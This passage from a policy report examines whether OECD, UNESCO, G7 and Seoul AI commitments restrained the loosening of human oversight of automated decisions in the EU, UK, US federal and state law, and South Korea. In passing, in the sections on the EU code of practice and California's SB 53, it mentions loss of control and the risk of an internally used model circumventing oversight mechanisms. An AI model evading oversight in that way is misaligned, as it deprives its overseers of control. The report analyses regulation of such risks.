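This turned out to be too optimistic. The country holding the Council's rotating presidency drafts its compromises, and the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a working document from April 2026, explains the presidency's second compromise. It kept Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions, but a recital would clarify that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if automation is not the only way to take it. The Commission had wanted to put nearly the same relaxation in the article itself. A recital can't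 override an article, but judges use recitals to interpret unclear words such as "necessary". The online lender would have gained a useful argument, though a less secure one than the Commission had offered. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, the same recital also restated the individual's right not to be subject to automated processing.

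The governments' retreat satisfies two parts of the test, because the Commission proposed a loosening and the Council narrowed it. But neither the Council presidency nor EDRi credits the OECD or UNESCO with any part in the change. The presidency attributed the new text on Article 22 to demands from "several delegations", meaning national governments, and wrote that it had also considered the data protection authorities' joint opinion on the bill. EDRi credits civil society, academics, data protection authorities and other experts.

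A delegate could have mentioned either organisation in a closed meeting, but binding law would still explain the outcome better, because it gave governments reasons to keep the prohibition without a Recommendation. The EU Charter makes the protection of personal data a fundamental right, the Court of Justice had recently interpreted Article 22 broadly, and the authorities that enforce the GDPR had examined the bill clause by clause.

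According to Turki, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus without carrying out a comprehensive impact assessment, which might have revealed a less visible influence. If the OECD Principles did discourage the Commission from proposing an even weaker Article 22, there is probably little public evidence of it.

The data protection bill is not yet law, and the current Article 22 applies until Parliament and the Council agree on a text and it takes effect. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, two weeks after ambassadors had considered a compromise without adopting it. Parliament still had no position by 25 October, and members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). The privacy group noyb classified 248 amendments from the centre-right European People's Party as weakening privacy.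 However, a joint draft report by Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026).

White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister for European affairs, said the Council's measures would reduce compliance costs and "boost competitiveness and innovation". But the bill covers subjects ranging from cookies to cybersecurity, so his remark doesn't show that competitive pressure led to the proposal on Article 22 specifically.

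### What the UK changed

When the United Kingdom left the EU, it copied the GDPR, including Article 22 on automated decisions, into its own law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D. The Act became law on 19 June 2025, and the new rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026.

An organisation may now use software alone to make a significant decision about someone without showing that the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. It still needs a lawful basis for using personal data, but this can be its own legitimate interests, provided the individual's interests do not outweigh them. An employer, for example, could let software reject job applicants on this basis. Parliament also created a list of "recognised" legitimate interests, such as preventing crime, that organisations can rely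 on without weighing the individual's interests, but not for fully automated decisions.

Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnic origin or religion. An organisation that uses such data needs the person's explicit consent, or it must show a substantial public interest and also show that the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

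| | EU law, December 2026 | Commission's proposal | UK law since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point for significant automated decisions | Prohibited, with exceptions | Allowed in listed circumstances | Allowed with safeguards |
| Need for a contract, consent or authorising law | Yes | Yes, with an easier contract test | Only when the decision uses sensitive data |
| Human intervention on request | Yes, in contract and consent cases | Yes, in the same cases | Yes |

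Whenever an organisation takes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, it must inform the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In the British version of the housing benefit example, these safeguards would let a claimant refused by software insist that a person become involved. But the Act does not specify how quickly this must happen or how senior that person must be.

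The new law changes little for many benefit claimants, because the Social Security Act 1998 already allowed a computer to make certain benefit decisions as long as an official was responsible for operating it. The law changes more for employers, insurers and other private organisations, which previously had to fit their decisions into one of the exceptions.

The British government argued that the old rule was confusing and discouraged harmless or useful automation, and that the new one keeps the protections that matter to individuals. It could also cite as an improvement the Act's definition of a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Under that definition, an employer cannot escape the safeguards by having a manager approve hundreds of rejections without reading them. However, ministers can specify in regulations what counts as meaningful, and a broad definition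 would take decisions outside the safeguards altogether.

Critics reply that the law has moved the effort from the organisation to the individual. Employers used to have to justify full automation before starting, whereas now an applicant who suspects a mistake has to ask for human intervention, often from a company with good reason to move on to the next candidate. This is a loosening even though the right to human intervention survives, because most such decisions no longer have to meet a condition that once applied to all of them.

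### Did the British change fall below the international texts?

The bill probably did not fall below the OECD Principles, because principle 1.2(b) refers only to a "capacity" for oversight, and human intervention on request is enough to meet that. The bill's supporters could easily have answered a peer who quoted the principle against it.

The UNESCO Recommendation offered better arguments. Its paragraph 26 says that a human should make decisions that are hard to reverse, and the Act has no such general rule. For instance, an insurer's software might cancel a policy the day before a flood. Even if an employee corrects the mistake two weeks later, the customer may have to argue about whether the damage was insured. The Act does come quite close to the staff review in the Recommendation's paragraph 38.

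The provisions on automated decisions mention none of the four instruments. Somebody may well have quoted one of them in the parliamentary debates, which this finding does not cover, but Parliament still passed the central change. At most, such a quotation could have helped to secure one of the safeguards, and those have other explanations.

### The proposal that Britain abandoned

The most likely British example of restraint dates from September 2021, when the Conservative government consulted on removing Article 22 altogether, as a taskforce of three Conservative members of Parliament had recommended. Removal would have let organisations take fully automated decisions under the ordinary data protection rules and ended people's specific right to human intervention.

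In June 2022 the government abandoned this idea. Most respondents to the consultation had opposed it, and the government acknowledged that many considered human review an important safeguard. It decided to recast the article as a right to safeguards. Two Conservative bills that took this approach failed to become law before the 2024 election, and the Labour government introduced its own version that October.

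The British government proposed repealing an oversight requirement, then backed down. On the public evidence, widespread opposition in the consultation from people and organisations in Britain is enough to explain why. A respondent may have cited the OECD or UNESCO, but that would pass the test only if a minister or another decision-maker had taken up the argument.

### The price of losing European data

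British ministers had another reason to be cautious, since the UK could lose the free flow of personal data from the EU. Under the GDPR, companies can send personal data freely to a country outside the EU if the Commission has decided that the country's data protection is adequate, meaning essentially equivalent to the EU's. Without such a decision, they usually need special contract terms or another safeguard. The New Economics Foundation and University College London estimated in 2020 that losing adequacy status would cost British firms £1 billion to £1.6 billion.

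The Commission granted Britain an adequacy decision in June 2021, three months before the consultation on abolishing Article 22. Unusually, the decision had an expiry date. In 2025 the EU extended it by six months, to 27 December, so that the Commission could assess the British bill in its final form. On 19 December 2025 the Commission renewed the decision until 27 December 2031. Britain's new rules on automated decisions took effect less than seven weeks later.

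In the first game's terms, *p* was close to 1 because the Commission was bound to read the Act, and *R* was large because many British companies depend on European data. One institution could also impose the penalty by refusing to renew, even if voters and investors noticed nothing. None of the four international instruments gives anybody comparable power over a national legislature.

Adequacy is therefore a good explanation for the government's general caution about data protection, but a less convincing one for the right to human intervention. In 2019 the Commission found Japan's protection adequate although Japan had no general law on automated decisions. It reasoned that when a company collects data in Europe, the company that makes the decision will usually be directly subject to the GDPR. By the same reasoning, the EU might have renewed Britain's adequacy status even if Parliament had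 abolished the right to human intervention.

British ministers could not count on that. Abolishing a right that British residents had under EU law would have looked worse than never having had it, and campaigners would have used the abolition to argue against renewal. As with the FATF's grey list, fear of the consequences could be enough to restrain ministers. Most likely, adequacy gave them a strong reason not to go too far, while the consultation showed them that human review was one of the protections people cared about most.

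The Council of Europe's data protection convention was probably less important. The original 1981 version has no rule on automated decisions. A modernised version gives people a right not to be subject to significant automated decisions unless their views are considered. Britain signed the modernised version in 2018 but had not ratified it when Parliament passed the Act. This requirement does not clearly include human intervention, so the Act's right to make representations would largely meet it.

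Court rulings explain less of what happened in Britain than in the EU. The SCHUFA judgment came after Brexit, so it does not bind British judges, and the UK Parliament was free to replace the article it interpreted.

Adequacy was more powerful than any of the four instruments, but it did not stop the loosening. The Commission accepted that Britain could drop the general prohibition and still offer essentially equivalent protection. The European Data Protection Board asked the Commission to look more closely at British ministers' new powers, including those over automated decisions. A minister who later defined meaningful involvement very broadly would therefore risk objections from the Commission, especially as 2031 approaches.

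Adequacy also has a weakness as a minimum standard, because the EU sets the level. If the EU adopts the easier contract test for its own lenders, the Commission will compare British law with a less demanding Article 22. Britain could then loosen its rules further without widening the gap with EU law. A change in EU law would not alter the UNESCO Recommendation, but Britain could ignore the Recommendation without losing access to European data.

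## Did the instruments restrain loosening in the United States?

The United States adheres to the OECD Recommendation, belongs to the G7 and joined the ministers' statement in Seoul. But it is hard to restrain its government with these texts, because since January 2025 the administration has openly treated caution about AI as a competitive handicap. The EU and Britain at least maintained that their changes kept people protected. Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’* reports that Vice-President JD Vance warned at the Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". President Trump later called American leadership a national security imperative because global competitors were racing to exploit the technology.

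A minimum standard has to withstand this reasoning. Even a small success in the United States would be strong evidence in the instruments' favour, though they might still work in a more willing country if they failed there.

### Which federal changes concern human oversight?

Much of American AI policy since then is general deregulation. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025 (archived in AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), the White House told agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. A repeal loosens human oversight only if it takes away somebody's power to watch, correct or stop an AI system, or weakens public supervision. Abolishing a duplicate form for firms that test delivery robots, for example, would not take away anyone's power to oversee the robots. Parts of the Plan could make oversight easier, since the White House also proposed research on controlling AI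 systems and on understanding why a model produces a given output.

| Measure | Effect on human oversight | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation of the 2023 executive order on AI, January 2025 | Ended an instruction to agencies on human review and a duty on developers to report safety tests | In effect |
| New guidance for federal agencies, April 2025 | Dropped notice and opt-out, kept human review and appeal | Agencies had until April 2026 to comply |
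| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Mostly general deregulation, with pressure on states through funding | Policy, not law |
| Executive order against state AI laws, December 2025 | None directly, but it threatens state rights to human review | Contested |
| Draft House bill, June 2026 | Would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of leading developers | Not law |

In the 2023 order, President Biden told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, to require safeguards such as "human consideration and remedies for adverse decisions made using AI". He also made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. This reporting duty, a form of public supervision, ended when Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. The safeguards for agencies lasted a little longer because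 OMB had already put them into its own memorandum.

A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order by signing a new one. There was no bill for a committee chair to delay, and hardly any time for anyone to cite the OECD Principles. An adviser may have mentioned them privately, but the revocation went ahead in full, so this case does not meet the test for restraint.

### What federal agencies must still do

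*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) replaced the Biden memorandum on 3 April 2025. In it, OMB director Russell Vought told agencies to adopt AI faster and cut bureaucratic bottlenecks, but he kept strict rules for "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's safety, rights or access to things like housing, credit and government services.

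An agency must test such a system and assess its likely effects before using it. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. Once the system is running, the agency must train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, build in a fail-safe. People affected by the system's decisions must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the system.

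The memorandum is far more specific than the OECD Principles, and agencies have to obey it. But it creates no rights for the public, so a claimant cannot sue an agency merely for ignoring it. Small pilot programmes are exempt from most of it. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk or be an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. A benefits office with too few caseworkers might well describe human review as such an impediment. It would have to publish a summary of the waiver and its justification, which critics could cite.

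MeriTalk reports that a White House fact sheet redefined these officers as "change agents and AI advocates". The official who decides whether an agency may skip a safeguard is therefore also responsible for promoting AI there.

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) compares the new guidance with the previous version and finds that agencies no longer have to notify people harmed by an AI-enabled decision or let people opt out of AI-enabled decisions. OMB also removed a range of education uses from the list of systems it presumes to be high-impact. Software that decides who gets federal student aid can still meet the general definition of high-impact, but an agency that thinks otherwise no longer has to put its reasons in writing.

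Dropping the notice requirement weakens the remaining right to human review. Suppose an agency uses software to deny a veteran's disability claim. She can still appeal, but unless another rule requires the agency to tell her, she may never learn that it used software. If she doesn't, she will argue about her medical history when the problem may be that the program misread a scanned form.

A critic could cite both international texts that address governments on this point. Under the OECD's principle 1.3, AI actors should make people aware when they are interacting with AI systems, and under paragraph 38 of the UNESCO Recommendation, people should know when AI has contributed to a decision. The administration could correctly reply that many federal laws already require an agency to explain a refusal, but the explanation need not mention the software. The new guidance comfortably satisfies the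 OECD Principles on human review.

### Why did human review survive?

Trump had ordered OMB to revise the memorandum within sixty days, in line with a policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance". OMB dropped notice and opt-out but kept human review, which it could also have dropped. Among the federal changes, this is the most likely case of the international instruments restraining loosening.

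Friedler and Selbst were surprised by how much of the Biden text OMB kept, and they offer several explanations. Congress had required such guidance in two statutes. The 2020 statute required OMB to address bias and other unintended consequences, and the 2022 statute required it to draw on the principles in an executive order that Trump had signed at the end of his first term. Those principles include regular monitoring and accountability, and neither Trump nor Biden rescinded them. Some of the same officials were also back in the White House. Writing new guidance from scratch and consulting the public on it would have been a lot of work, and agencies that together reported more than 2,000 uses of AI needed common instructions.

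The OECD Principles appear in this account only as background, in a list of similar documents from IBM, Google, Microsoft, the Pentagon and others. The main influence on the 2024 memorandum was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a Biden White House paper from which OMB took whole phrases about human consideration and fallback. Sorelle Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to the memorandum, so she may overrate the link, but she was well placed to notice if colleagues had relied on the OECD Principles.

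Part of the loosening therefore did not happen. But there is no public sign that anyone at OMB cited an international text to prevent it, and two binding statutes explain the result better.

A supporter of the OECD could still argue that its Principles had an indirect influence. The first Trump administration accepted them in May 2019, and about a year and a half later Trump signed the order with his own principles for federal agencies. Congress then wrote the order's principles into the 2022 statute, and OMB cited them again in 2025. Michael Kratsios, who welcomed the OECD text for the United States in 2019, now directs the White House science office. If the OECD Principles shaped the 2020 order, they helped in a small way to preserve human review five years later.

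This is the strongest evidence that an international commitment mattered to federal policy, but it is rather weak. Similar principles were common by 2019. Friedler and Selbst cite a review of 84 such documents, more than half of which covered transparency, fairness, responsibility, privacy and the avoidance of harm. An order with these themes would look much the same whether or not its drafters had used the OECD text. Drafts of the 2020 order or testimony from its drafters could show whether the OECD text influenced it.

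### The Action Plan on international codes

The Action Plan names the UN, the OECD, the G7 and the G20 among the bodies that have proposed frameworks for AI governance. It supports cooperation among like-minded countries but says too many of these efforts have advocated burdensome regulation or "vague 'codes of conduct'" that promote cultural agendas contrary to American values. It adds that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

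The White House does not specify which codes it means. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, sees an apparent jibe at the G7's code of conduct. That is plausible because the G7's Hiroshima code is the best-known code of conduct from the bodies on the list, though its eleven actions contain little that could be called a cultural agenda. The UNESCO Recommendation, which has chapters on gender and culture, fits the complaint better but is not called a code. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) treats opposition to Chinese influence as a recurring theme of the Plan, and this opposition may be the more important motive.

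The criticism also came from a group that welcomes the plan's more market-oriented approach. In *The New US AI Action Plan’s Missed Opportunity*, the National Taxpayers Union regrets that the White House left out engagement through the OECD, where the United States could have argued for proportionate rules.

The White House did not propose to leave the OECD or the G7, but told diplomats to use the country's position in such bodies to promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence. American officials may therefore try to change what the instruments recommend. A government has little reason to do that if it thinks the instruments have no effect.

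The Plan, though, makes these texts less useful to someone defending human oversight in Washington. An administration that has publicly called such codes vague and un-American is hard to embarrass for departing from one, and may even gain support by doing so. *R* in the first game would then be close to zero or negative.

### Leaving UNESCO again

The United States was outside UNESCO when the other members adopted the Recommendation because the first Trump administration had withdrawn. Nauert (2017), in *The United States Withdraws From UNESCO*, announced the decision on 12 October 2017, citing mounting arrears, the need for reform and anti-Israel bias. The withdrawal was to take effect in 2018 (Archaeological Institute of America, *Statement Regarding the United States of America’s Intention to Withdraw from UNESCO*). The country later rejoined, but two years after that, on 22 July 2025,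 the State Department announced another withdrawal, which takes effect at the end of 2026. It is the country's third withdrawal from UNESCO (Smithsonian magazine, *The U.S. Is Withdrawing From UNESCO for the Third Time*).

In the withdrawal announcement, *The United States Withdraws From The United Nations Educational, Scientific And Cultural*, Bruce (2025) objected to "divisive social and cultural causes", to UNESCO's focus on the UN's development goals and to its admission of Palestine. These reasons have nothing to do with human oversight of AI, so the withdrawal is not a loosening. The administration also did not need to leave UNESCO to loosen its oversight rules. When Trump revoked the 2023 order and OMB dropped the notice and opt-out requirements, the United States was still a member, and the Recommendation applied to it as much as to France or Japan.

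The United States can probably harm UNESCO more than UNESCO can harm it. UNESCO reformed its management after an earlier American withdrawal, in 1984, according to IGCC's *Here We Go Again*, and has since tried to protect its budget against another. Such an organisation is unlikely to criticise a large member over a clause in agency guidance.

### The attempts to override state laws

Congress has passed no general law on AI in the private sector, so most new American rights to human review come from the states. No U.S. state has adhered to the OECD Recommendation or joined UNESCO. The federal government endorsed human oversight internationally but has been trying to override state AI laws.

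Supporters of overriding state AI laws reasonably argue that a developer cannot easily train a different model for each of fifty states, and that a small firm may not be able to afford fifty sets of legal advice. A single federal standard with equivalent protection would solve both problems without loosening human oversight, but overriding the state laws without replacing them would loosen it.

The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which the House passed in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, the clearest defeat so far for a proposal to loosen AI rules in Washington. Opponents mainly argued that it would stop states from protecting children, consumers and musicians, and governors and attorneys general of both parties defended their own powers. These interests are enough to explain the vote, and citing the OECD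 Principles as well would not have changed the result.

Three weeks later the White House took a milder line in the Action Plan, which said that agencies should consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds but that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. In December 2025 Trump took a tougher line again, signing an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, so Colorado and California may keep enforcing their rules until Congress or a court overrides them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, has contested every such federal move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State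 AI* (2026).

In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would block state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) and write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). The 269-page text targets state laws on AI development and would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Labour unions and consumer groups opposed it, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group quoted by Roll Call thinks it does too little about advanced AI.

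The draft bill would have mixed effects on human oversight. It would probably suspend state laws on frontier developers, such as those in California, New York and Illinois, but regular federal audits could bring closer supervision of those developers than the states provide. A state right to have a person review a refused loan might survive, because it concerns the use of AI, not its development. There was still no comprehensive federal AI law in late October, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. The bill's sponsors have not retreated, so there is no result yet that could be attributed to any of the instruments.

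### Colorado's right to human review

Colorado adopted the first broad state law on high-risk AI in May 2024. The law let people appeal if software contributed to refusing them a job, a loan or a home, and the appeal had to allow for human review where technically feasible. Organisations that used such software also had to run a risk management programme and assess the software's effects every year.

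Colorado's law never took effect. It was due to start on 1 February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court in April 2026, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement was suspended. The state then repealed and replaced the law on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, eleven months after the original law was first due to give Coloradans a right to human review.

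*科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes Colorado's new rules for software that materially influences decisions on jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education or public benefits. An organisation must give notice before using such software. If the result is unfavourable, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's part in it, and to tell the person how to request "meaningful human review". People can also have wrong data corrected. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) explains that banks, for example, will have to show customers the data their AI used to refuse a loan.

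A person refused housing benefit in Colorado could request a review, as paragraph 38 of the UNESCO Recommendation calls for. They would also receive the notice that OMB's guidance no longer requires federal agencies to give.

Whether this is a retreat is disputed. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the state has shifted its attention from the technology to its outcomes. This fairly describes the review right, which survived and may even be stronger, since the summary of the new rules does not mention the old condition about technical feasibility. The argument is less convincing for the duties meant to prevent bad decisions, because the annual impact assessments seem to have been dropped, though organisations must keep records.

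Enforcement is also fairly gentle. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 companies have 60 days to correct a violation unless it was knowing or repeated. Much will depend on what "materially influence" means. The attorney general's office consulted on both a low and a high threshold. Under the high threshold, an employer whose software ranks 500 applicants could argue that the ranking was only a minor factor, even if the manager read only the top 30 applications.

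Tech and banking groups pressed the attorney general for more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months after the final rules appear or, failing that, staged deadlines that start with the most important duties, such as human review. The attorney general had kept the January date but promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objected that this promise is not binding. A loan applicant might object that it is too lenient, because a lender that forgets to offer her a review may face no consequences in the first months.

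The OECD had some influence in Colorado, where legislators defined an AI system in the 2024 law almost exactly as the OECD does. They also accepted compliance with recognised risk frameworks as evidence of care, but the frameworks they named came from the US standards institute NIST and the International Organization for Standardization, not from the OECD, UNESCO or the G7. The new law is built around a different term, "automated decision-making technology", so the OECD's definition is no longer central.

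Under the four-part test, the two postponements count against the instruments, because the state delayed human review in 2025 and again in 2026, whatever legislators may have said about the instruments in debate. The survival of human review in the new law could be better evidence of restraint, since a proposal to replace the whole Act could easily have removed it. But the right was already in the 2024 law, consumer protection has strong support in the state, and even the Chamber's fallback proposal gave human review high priority. The main business lobby wanted more time, not abolition, so legislators had little need for an international standard to keep the right. An argument from the OECD or UNESCO could still have mattered if it had persuaded a sponsor of the bill who wanted to drop the right to keep it, but neither the lawsuit nor the lobbying suggests that this happened.

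### Military systems

OMB's guidance does not cover AI in national security systems, and its rules on high-impact AI exempt intelligence agencies. For weapons, Vought refers agencies to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's own policy on autonomy. The directive, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, which does not necessarily mean that a person approves each shot. The Pentagon's ethical principles of 2020 also call for the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The OECD added its similar clause four years later.

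Neither the OECD nor the UNESCO text exempts the military. The OECD's override clause would apply to a drone that attacks the wrong vehicle, but the Principles contain nothing specific on the use of force. UNESCO's paragraphs on life and death decisions are much more relevant, but the Recommendation covers only ethical questions within UNESCO's mandate. A defence ministry could argue that weapons have little to do with education, science or culture.

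The Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments apply to developers whoever their customers are, but neither has a rule on weapons that select and attack targets without human approval. A developer that did not want its model used in such a weapon would have to rely on its own terms of use and its contract with the government. The government could look for a competitor with fewer conditions, and none of the four texts would oblige that competitor to refuse.

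## Have the instruments led to binding rules or delayed them?

A law could require that competitor to refuse. Even if the four instruments fail to stop governments from loosening human oversight, they could still matter by shaping laws, because a later government can repeal a law only with a vote, usually after a debate. The process by which a non-binding commitment becomes binding law is called hardening.

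A resemblance between an instrument and a law is weak evidence that the instrument led to the law, since both may draw on a company's policy or an older guideline. The evidence is stronger if the law's drafters acknowledge using the instrument, or if a distinctive phrase found in both appeared in the instrument first.

### The OECD's definition in the AI Act

EU legislators openly took much of the AI Act's definition of an AI system from the OECD. In the provisional deal of December 2023, negotiators aligned the definition with the OECD's approach to help distinguish AI from simpler software, according to the Council of the EU's press release, *Artificial intelligence act* (2023). They did not name the OECD in the Act's explanation of the definition, but they wanted the definition to be "closely aligned" with the work of international organisations, partly to help different countries' rules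 converge, according to the European Commission's *Recital 12* page.

The EU and the OECD seem to have influenced each other's definitions of AI. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *EU negotiators agreed on a definition of AI* (2023), the European Parliament's negotiators reportedly settled on a definition close to the OECD's in March 2023. Theirs referred to "explicit or implicit objectives", while the OECD's still referred to human-defined ones. The OECD adopted the newer phrase that November, so either it took the phrase from the EU negotiators or the two groups were working from the same drafts. The idea that an AI system "infers" how to generate its output went from the OECD to the EU. It is missing from the March text but appears in the OECD definition that eucrim's *Spotlight AI Act* quotes in its account of the December deal.

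The definition affects human oversight only by determining which systems the Act covers. Under recital 12, the definition should not cover systems that follow rules defined solely by people, so Article 14 does not require human oversight of a program that only compares incomes with a legal limit.

The duty of oversight itself developed from the EU's own non-binding guidelines, not from the OECD Principles. Recital 27 of the Act cites these guidelines, which an expert group wrote for the Commission in April 2019, a month before the OECD adopted its Principles. "Human agency and oversight" was the first of the group's seven requirements, and the OECD began to use those words only in 2024.

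### From Seoul to the EU code of practice

The AI Act also places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and stricter ones on those whose models pose systemic risks. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes a code of practice that explains how to fulfil these duties. A company may decline to sign the code, but it must then show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

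The first draft appeared in November 2024, six months after the Seoul summit, and its outline closely resembles the Seoul commitments. Companies would adopt a safety and security framework, decide who is responsible for systemic risk, bring in independent experts and publish information. The draft also includes an example of an "if-then" requirement, under which a model with a certain dangerous capability must have specific safeguards. The thresholds that companies promised in Seoul work in much the same way.

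In the chairs' opening statement and drafting principles, the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) cites an instruction in the Act to take international approaches into account. It gives as examples standards and metrics from AI safety institutes and standard-setting organisations. These sections do not mention Seoul, and the drafters did not say that they were turning the Seoul commitments into law.

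Tech Monitor reported that Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs, welcomed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 as a step towards an international governance regime. He later led the group on technical measures against systemic risk, so the commitments probably had some influence on the code. How much is unclear, because nearly 430 written submissions and a large literature on AI governance also informed the draft.

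The final version of the code, published in July 2025, is stricter than the Seoul commitments on loss of control. Every signatory must assess it as a systemic risk, whereas under the Seoul commitments each company could choose which severe risks to cover and could write a framework about weapons and cyberattacks alone. Signatories also promise not to go ahead with a model unless they have judged its systemic risks acceptable, though each still sets its own criteria. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that breach the underlying duties.

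The code may in turn affect the commitments. Under the Seoul commitments, as published by the UK government, companies will take emerging best practice and international standards into account. If regulators and researchers come to regard the European code as best practice, even a signatory that sells nothing in Europe will have promised to consider it.

### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

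California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn about catastrophic risks. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which is close to what the companies promised in Seoul.

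New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue from 1 January 2027, but will give them only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

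These laws are mainly about disclosure. California's comes closest to human oversight by requiring a developer to describe how it manages the risk that a model it uses internally will circumvent oversight mechanisms. The developer can meet this requirement as it sees fit. The law places no general duty on developers to have a person approve a model's actions or to be able to shut the model down, and it gives job applicants rejected by a model no right to a review.

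The audits in Illinois may do more for public supervision than the disclosure rules. An outside auditor who reads a company's records could discover that its release committee has not met for a year, which nobody could learn from the published framework.

Laws that require companies to follow their own voluntary frameworks, without prescribing their contents, also give companies a reason to promise less. A developer that writes "we will have outsiders test our safeguards" can now break the law by not doing so, but it can avoid that risk by writing "we may" instead. xAI and Google DeepMind had already made that kind of change to some of their promises in 2025.

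### Did these laws come from Seoul or from the companies?

Some companies, starting with Anthropic, adopted safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the Seoul commitments and the later laws could both be based on company policies. If so, California might have passed much the same law without the summit.

The history of the California law, SB 53, supports this explanation. Its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, had introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. That bill would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety protocol and to be able to shut a model down completely. The California legislature therefore had a proposal for a mandatory safety document three months before companies made their promises in Seoul. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. SB 53 kept the safety document but dropped the shutdown requirement, which was the part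 most relevant to human oversight.

In SB 53's findings, legislators credit the industry rather than a summit with frontier frameworks. They describe the frameworks as a practice that major developers had already established voluntarily, but say that not all of these developers report consistently enough. Anthropic likewise credits a movement it helped start, though a company has good reason to overrate its own influence.

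The Seoul commitments may still have made the laws easier to pass, because many more companies had frameworks after the deadline. With twelve companies having one instead of three, a legislator who wants to make frameworks compulsory is mostly asking the remaining companies to catch up, and the leading companies have less to lose by supporting her. If so, Seoul contributed by spreading a practice that others had invented. Early drafts of the bills or testimony from their sponsors could show whether legislators saw it that way.

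### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, writes human oversight into law more directly than the American states do. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, companies that offer high-impact AI must prepare safety and trustworthiness measures, including human oversight, risk management plans, record-keeping and ways to explain the system's results. Separately, developers of very large models may have to identify, assess and reduce risks if training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and the model meets further criteria, such as a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights.

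The science ministry, which describes its approach as "minimum regulation", is generally not investigating companies or imposing fines under the Act during a grace period of at least one year, except in cases of serious harm, such as deaths or violations of human rights. A bank whose overseer approves every automated refusal without reading it would therefore probably face no penalty until at least late January 2027. The oversight duty is new, so the grace period doesn't loosen an earlier requirement. But until the ministry begins to enforce the duty, it works much like a voluntary commitment, though one supported by an official helpdesk.

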